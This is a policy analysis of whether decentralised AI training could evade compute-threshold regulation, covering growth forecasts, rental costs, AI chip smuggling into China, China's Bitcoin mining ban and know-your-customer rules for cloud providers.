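For a government enforcing a fixed compute limit, when decentralised training could reach that limit matters more than whether volunteers ever catch up with xAI. The table starts from Covenant-72B's 4.8e23 FLOP in March 2026 and shows when a decentralised run would reach various amounts of compute if growth continued at Epoch AI's long-run rate or at the slower rate since late 2024.

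| Target | Multiple of Covenant-72B | At 20-fold a year | At fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP, proposed international ban | 2 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| 1e25 FLOP, EU systemic risk | 21 | March 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 1e26 FLOP, California frontier model | 210 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 5e26 FLOP, Grok 4 | 1,040 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| The frontier, if it grows fivefold a year | 3,000 and moving | About 2032 | Never |

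Both dates for 1e24 have passed without any known decentralised run of that size, so even the growth rate in the slower column may be too high. Slower growth would only delay when a project crosses a fixed limit, but a project that grows more slowly than the frontier falls further behind it every year.

Legislators can raise a threshold as the frontier advances. Ansari criticises the EU's threshold for staying fixed while frontier compute doubles about every six months, and notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 1e26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. If the EU did that, decentralised projects would probably stay below the threshold for years, and the law would still cover the companies it was mainly written for. A cap is harder to raise, because if a government bans runs above 1e24 FLOP in the belief that the resulting models would be dangerous, that reason still applies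 once volunteers can train them.

Epoch AI similarly concludes that where enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres, regulation can reach only models that need more training compute than decentralised projects can supply. That threshold is currently somewhere around 5e23 FLOP and will rise as these projects become able to complete larger runs.

### What another year of growth would take

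Renting the hardware for a run of 1e25 FLOP would cost roughly $40 million to $55 million, and a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost ten times that. These estimates are scaled up from Covenant-72B, which used about one twenty-first of the compute of a 1e25 FLOP run. Cruz says that a server of the kind Covenant-72B required, with eight B200 chips, rents for about $50 an hour. The run used an average of about 17 such servers, or 24 counting spares, for 91 days, which would have cost about $2 million to $3 million at that price.

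Those sums are small for a large AI company but large for the decentralised projects. Kryś and colleagues found that the best-known start-ups had raised $145 million in total by mid-2025. Chips are getting cheaper only gradually. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49 per cent more AI chip performance each year, so most of a 20-fold increase would have to come from something other than cheaper chips.

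Training for longer would help a little. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A nine-month run is three times as long as Covenant-72B's, so the remaining factor of about seven in a 20-fold increase would have to come from more hardware or better use of it. Once its runs last nine months, a project would need 20 times the hardware to grow another 20-fold the following year.

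Volunteers' hardware could replace some of the money, but few people have offered the right kind. Cruz writes that "almost no one can join" Covenant-72B because of its requirements, though he works for a rival project that splits its model across single graphics cards. Pluralis attracted more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards to an earlier open run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. The volunteer computing project Folding@home had 280,000 GPUs at its peak.

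Businesses may have more spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that a lot of AI hardware belongs to owners other than OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest rivals, although those labs' share could rise sharply within a few years. But the hardware is not necessarily idle, and an owner with paying customers has little reason to lend it to strangers.

The slow connections look less of an obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available methods for reducing communication, and Epoch AI calculated what adding others would allow. Rounding each number to 4 bits instead of 8 halves the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the numbers divides it by four again, so the same connection could serve a model eight times as large. If the training data grows in proportion, compute rises with the square of the model's size, or 64-fold. Communicating while the chips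 are still working would allow a model twice as large again, and so another fourfold increase in compute:

6e22 × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5e25 FLOP

The methods would therefore just about be enough to reach the EU's threshold if they worked together at that size. Covenant-72B, which has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, is good evidence for most of the first step. But nobody has tested the whole combination with hundreds of full copies of the model, and Cruz thinks adding copies brings diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen.

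Projects also have to last long enough to organise the next run. When Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after announcing its model, the price of TAO fell by 15 per cent, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. TAO Daily reported that the team's successors planned a 30-billion-parameter model within a month. By August they had released one with 10 billion. Continued 20-fold growth would require a stable organisation, tens of millions of dollars and many more participants. In autumn 2026, no project clearly has all three.

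### One company with many large sites

Well-funded companies can spread out their training much more easily. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a hypothetical case in which one company connects 23 sites in the eastern United States for distributed training.

Each site would be near a gas power station with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together, the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, more than any US power station can produce. They would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips and could perform 5e28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's training compute, in about 100 days.

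The company wouldn't need DiLoCo or its successors. Epoch AI assumes ordinary data-parallel training with 1.8 million steps, each processing 1.1 billion tokens in about 4.8 seconds. To slow the run by no more than 5 per cent, each exchange would have to finish within about a quarter of a second. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre joining the sites, so the distance is not an obstacle. Sending the gradients in the remaining time would require a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

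Laying the fibre for that much bandwidth would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million, together less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, since a network has more parts that can fail and more local authorities to satisfy. It expects them to spread out only when no single place can supply enough electricity. Another motive, according to Google DeepMind (2026), is that combining old and new chips in one run keeps older equipment useful for longer.

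The 23 sites would not be hard to find. Even the smallest would have about 110,000 chips, enough to trigger the reporting rule for clusters in President Biden's revoked executive order. The company would also have to apply for grid connections and dig trenches across several states. Researchers without legal powers already track such sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a public database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers.

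Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that hardware spread over small sites could exceed existing and proposed limits, but at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The costs are very uncertain because the result extrapolates well beyond the size of any published run of this kind.

### Four views of what this means for regulation

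Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds are failing. He wrote it in late 2024, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Ball was already sceptical of thresholds because computing gets cheaper and developers use it more efficiently. Decentralised training adds a problem for rules that require data centres to identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute. He argues that a government that publishes this amount tells anyone who wants to avoid the check how small to make each piece of a run.

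Ball admitted that nobody knew whether training could work across data centres with different owners or on different types of hardware. Such training has since worked at modest scale, for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. His objection is strongest against reporting rules that cover one facility or provider at a time. It is weaker against the duties themselves, which depend on the run's total compute, though a regulator still has to find the run.

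Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the opposite view. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even by combining several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know who rents large amounts of computing power from them. The argument is convincing for frontier training, and the 10-gigawatt study supports it, but it depends on such training being very expensive. It doesn't apply to a cap of 1e24 FLOP, which Covenant-72B's participants could have exceeded for a few million dollars. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning might weaken its conclusion, because it needs less communication and so might not require large sites or new fibre.

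Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the whole attempt to limit AI training compute is misconceived. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is a use of the general digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software. Controlling AI at its source would mean controlling all four, which would seriously harm free expression and competition and concentrate power dangerously. In a later version of the argument, *It's just distributed computing*, he writes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead.

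Mueller's claim is too strong for a high limit. To enforce a rule at 1e26 FLOP, a government needs to watch data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips and can ignore almost every other computer in the world. His argument is stronger for lower limits, which smaller and more ordinary collections of hardware could reach. At 1e24 FLOP, the government would have to watch universities and medium-sized businesses too. Rules for applications would avoid that intrusion, but they take effect only once a model is in use, so they can't prevent certain models from existing, as supporters of a cap want.

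Kryś and colleagues take a position between these. They agree that spreading out a run makes it harder to detect and shut down, but stress that the run still needs just as much compute. Whoever controls the supply of advanced chips therefore keeps some influence, and they expect export controls to remain relevant. They suggest basing these controls more on memory speed and on the equipment that links chips within a machine. Covenant-72B fits this view, since every participant needed eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips in one server. However, export controls would not affect a group whose members all bought or rented their chips legally in the United States.

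Kryś and colleagues also say governments might not need to intervene at all if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier while defences against misuse improve. Epoch AI's forecast makes it likely that decentralised models will stay well behind for now. They wouldn't stay behind under a strict cap, because the cap would also stop frontier models from advancing.

### How a cap would change the incentives

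Every growth rate in these forecasts comes from a period when large training runs were legal. Epoch AI assumes that the leading companies will ignore training over the internet because they can build better data centres. If a government forbade them to use those data centres for larger models, that reason would disappear. The companies would probably obey because they have a lot to lose, but some of their investors or former employees might look for another way to train them.

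A cap would also help decentralised projects catch up, because the largest lawful training runs would stop growing. If lawful training stopped at the level of Grok 4, a project growing 20-fold a year would need about 2.3 years to match it, instead of the five or more that Epoch AI expects. Under a cap of 1e24 FLOP, a run only slightly larger than Covenant-72B could use more compute than any new lawful run. Today a run of that size produces a model similar to one from 2023, and hardly anyone would break the law to get one. Under a cap, the incentive to do so would depend partly on whether people could still use the stronger models that companies had already trained.

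Prohibition would also hurt the projects by making recruitment harder and threatening the venture capital they rely on and the openly traded token that pays some of their contributors. Ball expects prohibition to help the projects more than it hurts them. He compares attempts to control AI with the war on drugs and predicts that they would drive development out of sight.

Past growth rates can't settle which effect would be stronger, because no government has yet banned a decentralised training run.

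## Chip ownership, smuggling and the Chinese ban on Bitcoin mining

Two governments have tried something similar to a ban on decentralised training. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which tests whether a government can control chips after their first sale. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which many separate owners did on scattered machines. Both policies had large effects, but people evaded both. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and within months of the mining ban about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining seemed to be taking place there again.

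### Who owns the chips

The best figures for the world's stock of AI chips are estimates by outsiders. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), a study of smuggling, implies a higher figure of about 22 million at the end of 2025, since it calls 660,000 H100-equivalents roughly 3 per cent of the world stock. If the 3 per cent is rounded, the stock could be anywhere from 19 to 26 million.

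The count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that Nvidia mostly sells to companies such as Supermicro, which build the chips into servers. These companies then sell the servers, sometimes through several layers of distributors, so Nvidia often doesn't know where a chip ends up.

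Controls at chip factories can also fail. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC produced 2 to 3 million pieces of silicon for China's Huawei. Each of Huawei's Ascend processors contains two of these pieces, and packaging, the step that joins them, succeeds about three-quarters of the time. The silicon was therefore enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million processors. In 2025, US officials were investigating TSMC's role.

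A few technology companies own most of the world's AI compute: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some definitions, Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The table combines this information on ownership with estimates of use at the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main owner of the hardware |
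|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

These five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the stock. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about frontier training by questioning fewer than ten companies. But Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of the stock to "other" owners outside the main groups it tracks. Its totals leave out smuggled chips and don't show where each company keeps its chips. Its separate map of large data centres covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

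Reaching 1e26 FLOP in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, about one in every 760 of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents. Reaching 1e24 FLOP in the same time takes 290, or one in 76,000. Officials could therefore lose track of enough chips for someone to break a 1e24 limit, even if those chips were far too few to break a 1e26 limit.

### Which data centres an outsider can find

A large AI data centre needs an electrical substation and rows of cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images. Its owner usually has to apply for building permits and a grid connection, which can leave public records. Ansari adds that infrared cameras can detect the heat from undeclared sites, and that an inspector could roughly estimate a site's compute from its power use. But the inspector couldn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and Ansari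 found no published study of how often this method raises a false alarm.

All these signs weaken as sites get smaller. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI says the same power could supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes, so one H100-equivalent uses slightly less electricity than a house. At that rate, the hardware for a 100-day run at each limit would need the following:

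| Training compute | H100s | Power | Equivalent in US homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | 250 |
| 1e25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | 2,500 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 29,000 | 32 megawatts | 25,000 |

The signs probably stop being distinctive somewhere between 3 and 30 megawatts, though this estimate is based only on power use and nobody seems to have tested it. A 30-megawatt site needs a substantial grid connection and a large cooling plant, but a 3-megawatt site could share a building with ordinary servers or occupy part of a factory. A 0.3-megawatt site would be very hard to pick out from above. Ansari's own example of a distinctive load is the training of BLOOM, an open language model, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or about as much as 120 homes.

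A 1e26 run split evenly over 100 sites would need only 290 H100s at each site, and a Covenant-72B node, equal to about 18 H100s, would use about as much power as 15 homes. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that small sites would still need huge fibre-optic links, whose construction would be easy to track. Their point holds for ordinary training, but methods such as DiLoCo were designed to work without such links. An authority enforcing limits on runs that use these methods would depend much more on records of who bought the chips.

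### How chips leave legal ownership

US export controls show how hard it is to keep such records accurate. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply. It relaxed that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. The controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and whether it has passed through a third country, as Ansari points out, but they provide no way to do either.

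Grunewald and Fist describe a case uncovered by The Information, a technology news site. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. Some weeks after the chips arrived, they went on to China. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, so the plan depended on the rented space.

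Other smugglers have labelled their shipments as tea or toys. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives quotes a report that some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck the copies on other servers before an inspection. An inspector who only compared the numbers with a list would have found nothing wrong.

The agency responsible for catching chip smugglers, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is small. It had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, while Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The bureau had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and China also reportedly limit its investigations inside China.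 Epoch AI notes that selling the chips is legal there.

Exporters have limited reason to make up for this. They face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have an incentive to do the minimum checks and avoid learning more about their customers. The smuggling record therefore reflects a cheaply run system with weak duties on sellers. Better-funded enforcement might do considerably better.

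### How many chips reached China

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their model considers two routes. On the first, resellers use shell companies to buy fairly small batches. The number of resellers is between 38 and 150, based on press reports and the authors' own search of Chinese online marketplaces, and each sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Taking the middle of each range on a multiplicative scale gives a result close to the published one:

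75 resellers × 1,560 chips a year ≈ 117,000 chips

On the second route, between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Each orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sends at least 40 per cent of them to China. The model gives a 75 per cent chance that smugglers used only the first route and a 20 per cent chance that they used both. The remaining 5 per cent allows for the whole framework being wrong.

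These inputs are unreliable. Some sellers in online marketplaces have no chips, and journalists are more likely to hear about big orders than typical ones. Earlier estimates were also far lower. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand.

Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure blends two estimates. One extends the CNAS reseller model and gives about 700,000. The other starts from court cases and press investigations, reduces their totals for allegations that may be false, and scales them up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000.

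The second method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a middle value of about 25 per cent, which it supports partly with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders. If investigators had already found most of the large schemes, the total would be much closer to the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in the listed cases.

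Two allegations make up about 90 per cent of that list. In the first, US prosecutors have indicted several Supermicro employees for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of servers towards China through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment states only that servers worth $510 million reached China. The second concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips are not proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

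Smaller cases have gone further in court. A plea deal supports Epoch AI's figure of 1,776 H100s diverted by a company called Hao Global. In early 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud for allegedly lying about the final customer for servers worth $390 million.

Having to smuggle chips into China has raised their price there, but buyers can still get them. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI's cases suggest a larger premium, with resale prices up to about twice what the server maker charged. At the $50,000 per chip that the Chinese company in the Malaysian case paid, 290 H100s would cost about $14.5 million.

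### What the smuggled chips could train

The formula for estimating training compute from hardware converts these totals into a training run. For Epoch AI's central estimate, at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days:

660,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 2.3e27 FLOP

That is more than four times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI's range gives 1e27 to 5.5e27 FLOP. If all 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate were H100s, they would give 4.8e26 FLOP, about the same as the estimate for Grok 4. Grunewald and Fist also assume 40 per cent utilisation when they compare smuggled chips with China's other supplies.

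No one could have carried out the larger run, because the chips arrived over two years and went to many buyers. Much of the hardware is also presumably used to answer users' questions instead of training models. The conversion shows only how much computing power escaped control.

Individual orders are more informative about a cap. The 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case could perform 8.3e24 FLOP in 100 days, which is over eight times the proposed 1e24 cap and not far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If those were H100s, a fairly ordinary black-market order would be roughly enough to reach 1e24 FLOP in the same time.

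The export controls look better when judged by their own aim, which is to slow a rival. The central estimate of the leakage is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but about a third of China's. Grunewald and Fist believe that the controls still significantly constrain Chinese companies, and they quote the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying in 2024 that his problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. The controls can therefore succeed despite leaks of this size, but a cap is meant to stop every run above a fixed limit, and one leaked shipment could be enough to break it.

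### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

US officials had few powers inside China, but the Chinese government had extensive powers over the miners there. It ordered a halt to mining in June 2021, and Forkast reports that a blanket ban followed in September. The mining executive Fred Thiel told The Information at the time that provinces had announced they were shutting mines down, and some owners sold their machines or moved them to countries such as Kazakhstan.

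The table shows China's estimated share of the Bitcoin network's total speed, or hashrate. The figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, some via ForkLog. The last two come from Hashrate Index, an industry data service that uses a different method, as reported in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* and by ForkLog.

| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Over 65% |
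| March 2021 | 49.1% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Spring 2026 | 12% |

China's share had already fallen by about 20 percentage points in the year before the ban, so the ban didn't cause the whole decline, but it did make many machines stop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives national figures that imply the whole network's hashrate averaged about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021, and it reports a fall to 57 on 27 June. Analysts estimate the total from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, so miners could not have faked this fall by disguising their location.

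The lost capacity soon reappeared elsewhere. The network was back to 194 exahashes per second by late December, and American miners' output rose from 26 in June to 71 in January 2022. Kazakhstan had 18 per cent of the network by August. The ban reduced mining much more in China than worldwide, and a compute cap in one country might similarly drive training abroad.

The miners who stayed used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites to avoid detection, according to the Cambridge team. Some also hid their internet addresses. These precautions suggest that the authorities were looking at electricity use and network traffic, as an inspector searching for AI training probably would.

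#### How reliable the mining figures are

The Cambridge figures come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their efforts and share the rewards. The pools record each miner's internet address, which the Cambridge team uses to work out the miner's country. A miner who connects through a foreign server appears to be in that server's country. In these data, Germany and Ireland together had about 5 per cent of the network, although the team knew of no significant mining in either.

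Bitcoin mining in China therefore probably did not fall to zero and then suddenly return. The team doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many kept mining and disguised their location until they felt safer using Chinese servers again.

The same data support this explanation. The published shares imply that the whole network grew from about 121 exahashes per second in August to 137 in September, an increase of 16, while China's reported total rose from zero to 30. If those figures were right, all other countries together lost about 14, even though Kazakhstan was still growing. More probably, at least 14 exahashes per second were already being mined in China in August under foreign addresses, which would have given China a true share of 12 per cent or more.

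Hashrate Index's newer estimates combine pool data with sales of machines and the use of particular mining software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*. They may be less distorted by disguised addresses, but they can't be compared directly with the older figures. CoinGeek reports that Cambridge's more recent survey of mining companies has no data on China and that American companies were much more likely to take part.

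A reported crackdown in December 2025 shows how uncertain these figures can be. Industry sources told Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, that miners in Xinjiang had switched off as much as 100 exahashes per second, and one claimed that at least 400,000 machines had stopped. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the drop at about 20 exahashes per second. Hashrate Index had estimated China's total at about 145, so the shutdown affected between a seventh and two-thirds of the country's illegal mining. On either figure, a large industry had been operating more than four years after the ban, and the authorities could still close a substantial part of it when they tried.

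### How far the two cases apply to AI training

Bitcoin mining is easier to do in secret than AI training. A police raid on one mining site doesn't interrupt the others, and miners are paid as they work. A training run pays nothing until its model is good enough to use, which may take months. If investigators catch one participant in a training run, the records on that participant's machine may also help them find the others.

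The equipment is different too. The figures for Xinjiang imply that a mining machine draws about 3 kilowatts, while a Covenant-72B node would need about 20. Mining machines can also be old or mismatched. Demand for data-centre AI chips is so high that a small group may struggle to get enough even legally.

Owners of AI chips, however, can more plausibly claim to be using them legally. A Bitcoin machine can do little except mine, so finding one running in China was good evidence of an offence. A company could use its AI chips for a banned training run at night and serve ordinary customers with them during the day, so investigators who found the chips would still have to establish what they had been used for.

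Electricity may not be much of an obstacle to a hidden training network, which would run short of chips long before it ran short of power. If miners in Xinjiang really were using 1.3 gigawatts illegally, the same power could have supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The lower estimate of the shutdown implies enough power for roughly 240,000, still eight times what a 100-day run of 1e26 FLOP requires. Chinese miners obtained that power despite a national ban, though local officials may have tolerated some of them.

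Control over new chips therefore matters more for AI than control over mining machines did for Bitcoin. Such control would be most useful against large training runs, which need many recent chips at once. Smugglers would probably have to make big purchases to supply those runs, and the two largest alleged smuggling schemes both involved big buyers with business records that investigators could examine. Registering chips and verifying their location, as some have proposed, would make such records more useful. However, a group that needs only 290 H100s could buy them secondhand, rent them or divide the order among several members.

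Smugglers may be able to obtain even the larger quantity. If the allegations are true, the Supermicro scheme diverted nearly five times the hardware needed for a 1e26 run before prosecutors brought charges. Its customers were in a country where they could buy the chips legally and where US investigators had little access. A smuggler supplying a banned run inside a country that enforced the cap would have neither advantage. The cap would therefore be much harder to enforce if a country with a large chip industry or many data centres refused to join.

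## What cloud companies and GPU marketplaces can see and report

Anyone who can't buy enough chips for a training run can rent them. Renting has one advantage over a sale for regulators, because the chips stay with a company that knows who is paying and can cut the customer off at any time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) favors controls on renting partly because nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. Cloud companies already record enough to notice a large training run, but the main US rule on the subject, in force since November 2026, covers only customers from China and other restricted countries.

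### What a provider records

Cloud companies don't normally look at a customer's code or data unless they need to fix a fault or have a legal order. They collect a lot of other information, mostly to bill accurately and keep the machines working. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones, from Amazon to Lambda. They sorted this information by how useful each type would be to a regulator.

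| Type of record | Examples | Already collected? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Who is renting |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | The most compute the job could have used |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Type of job, compute used |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | By some providers | Type of job, compute used |
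| Contents | Code, training data, settings | No | What exactly the customer is training |

Billing records are the most reliable because the provider creates them. Names and addresses come from the customer, so someone has to check them. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing a procedure from banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a high-risk client.

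A provider can estimate a customer's compute by applying the hardware formula to the bill, or it can read counters on the chips that record the work they did. Estimates from the bill can be wrong. For example, Heim and colleagues write that 1e26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, but by the hardware formula that many chips would perform nearly 1.6e26, and about 38,000 would be enough for 1e26.

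### Telling training from other work

A provider looking for the largest training runs can first rule out nearly all its customers by the size of their rentals, because few rent thousands of data-centre chips joined by fast links. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside internet. A model serving the public instead receives requests from outside, and their number usually rises and falls during the day.

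Researchers have trained programs to sort jobs by such measurements. Heim and colleagues cite one that used data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT system and identified, with 95 per cent accuracy, which of ten model designs a job involved. Other programs were about as accurate on other kinds of heavy computing, some using only power readings.

The method would probably be less accurate in practice than these results suggest. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and a commercial cloud has far more variety. Identifying a model's design is also a different task from deciding whether a job is training at all. Even a 5 per cent error rate could make most flags false. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that it should report, and its program classifies both kinds correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will catch nine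 or ten of the real runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six flags will be false.

Heim and colleagues therefore propose asking customers to declare what a large job is for and using the program to check the declaration. A person would follow up doubtful cases. They rate recognising large training runs as "likely feasible" and measuring their compute as "feasible". They thought checking finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, was not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data, though security features in newer chips might change that.

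Spreading training over many sites removes some of the clues. Each site is smaller and exchanges data with the outside at intervals, whereas Heim and colleagues expected little outside traffic. These exchanges are themselves a clue, but a weak one. A Covenant-72B node uploaded about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, an average of roughly 13 megabits per second, which is ordinary for a server in a data centre.

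### What a run of 1e25 FLOP would cost to rent

At 40 per cent utilisation, 1e25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days:

2,900 chips × 100 days × 24 hours ≈ 7 million chip-hours

Cruz's price of about $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s works out at $6.25 per chip. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the same money buys an H100-equivalent for about $2.75 an hour:

7 million chip-hours × $2.75 ≈ $19 million

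The earlier estimate of $40 million to $55 million for a run of this size was higher mainly because it was scaled up from Covenant-72B, which used its chips less efficiently and kept spare servers running. A customer reserving thousands of chips might get a discount or, during a shortage, pay more.

| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Chip-hours | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 290 | 0.7 million | $1.9 million |
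| 1e25 FLOP | 2,900 | 7 million | $19 million |
| 1e26 FLOP | 29,000 | 70 million | $190 million |

The provider's sales staff would certainly notice an order for 2,900 H100s, because the customer would pay about $190,000 a day and need a large block of connected machines for more than three months. This might be the biggest account at a small cloud company, but it would be a good rather than extraordinary one at the largest, since OpenAI alone was using about 600 times as much hardware at the end of 2025.

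A cloud company could tell from the bill that a customer had rented enough computing to train a model with 1e25 FLOP, but not whether the customer had done so. The same chips could have trained ten smaller models or run a model that answers questions from the public. To find out, the company would need a declaration from the customer or the technical records. If the customer was American and the company had no reason to ask, it might never do so.

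Even the order for a 1e24 FLOP training run would be ordinary, because it would be for 36 or 37 servers at a price that a university department or a medium-sized business might pay.

### The role proposed for cloud companies

Egan and Heim's scheme is a know-your-customer check, which requires a business to verify a customer's identity before serving them, as banks have done for decades. The US government would set a threshold in total operations, which a cloud company can calculate from the chip-hours it bills, and would revise the threshold as training methods improved. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report any customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. The government could then order providers to refuse particular customers.

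Heim and colleagues would go further by having providers protect models from theft, check that customers' reports to the government are true, and cut off customers who break the rules, as well as keep records. Before getting chips for a large training run, a developer might have to prove to the cloud company that it had notified the government. Cutting off an account is technically easy, since the provider controls the machines and already does this to customers who break its terms.

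The scheme works less well when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners. Google trains on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in the success of developers who rent from them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and they suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections. A cap would need both, because the companies best able to exceed it would otherwise be reporting on themselves or their business partners.

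### The law in December 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The proposal would also have required them to report any foreign customer who trained a model with more than 1e26 operations. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already argued that broad identity checks would threaten privacy and competitiveness and do little to stop cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and the department appears never to have issued a final rule.

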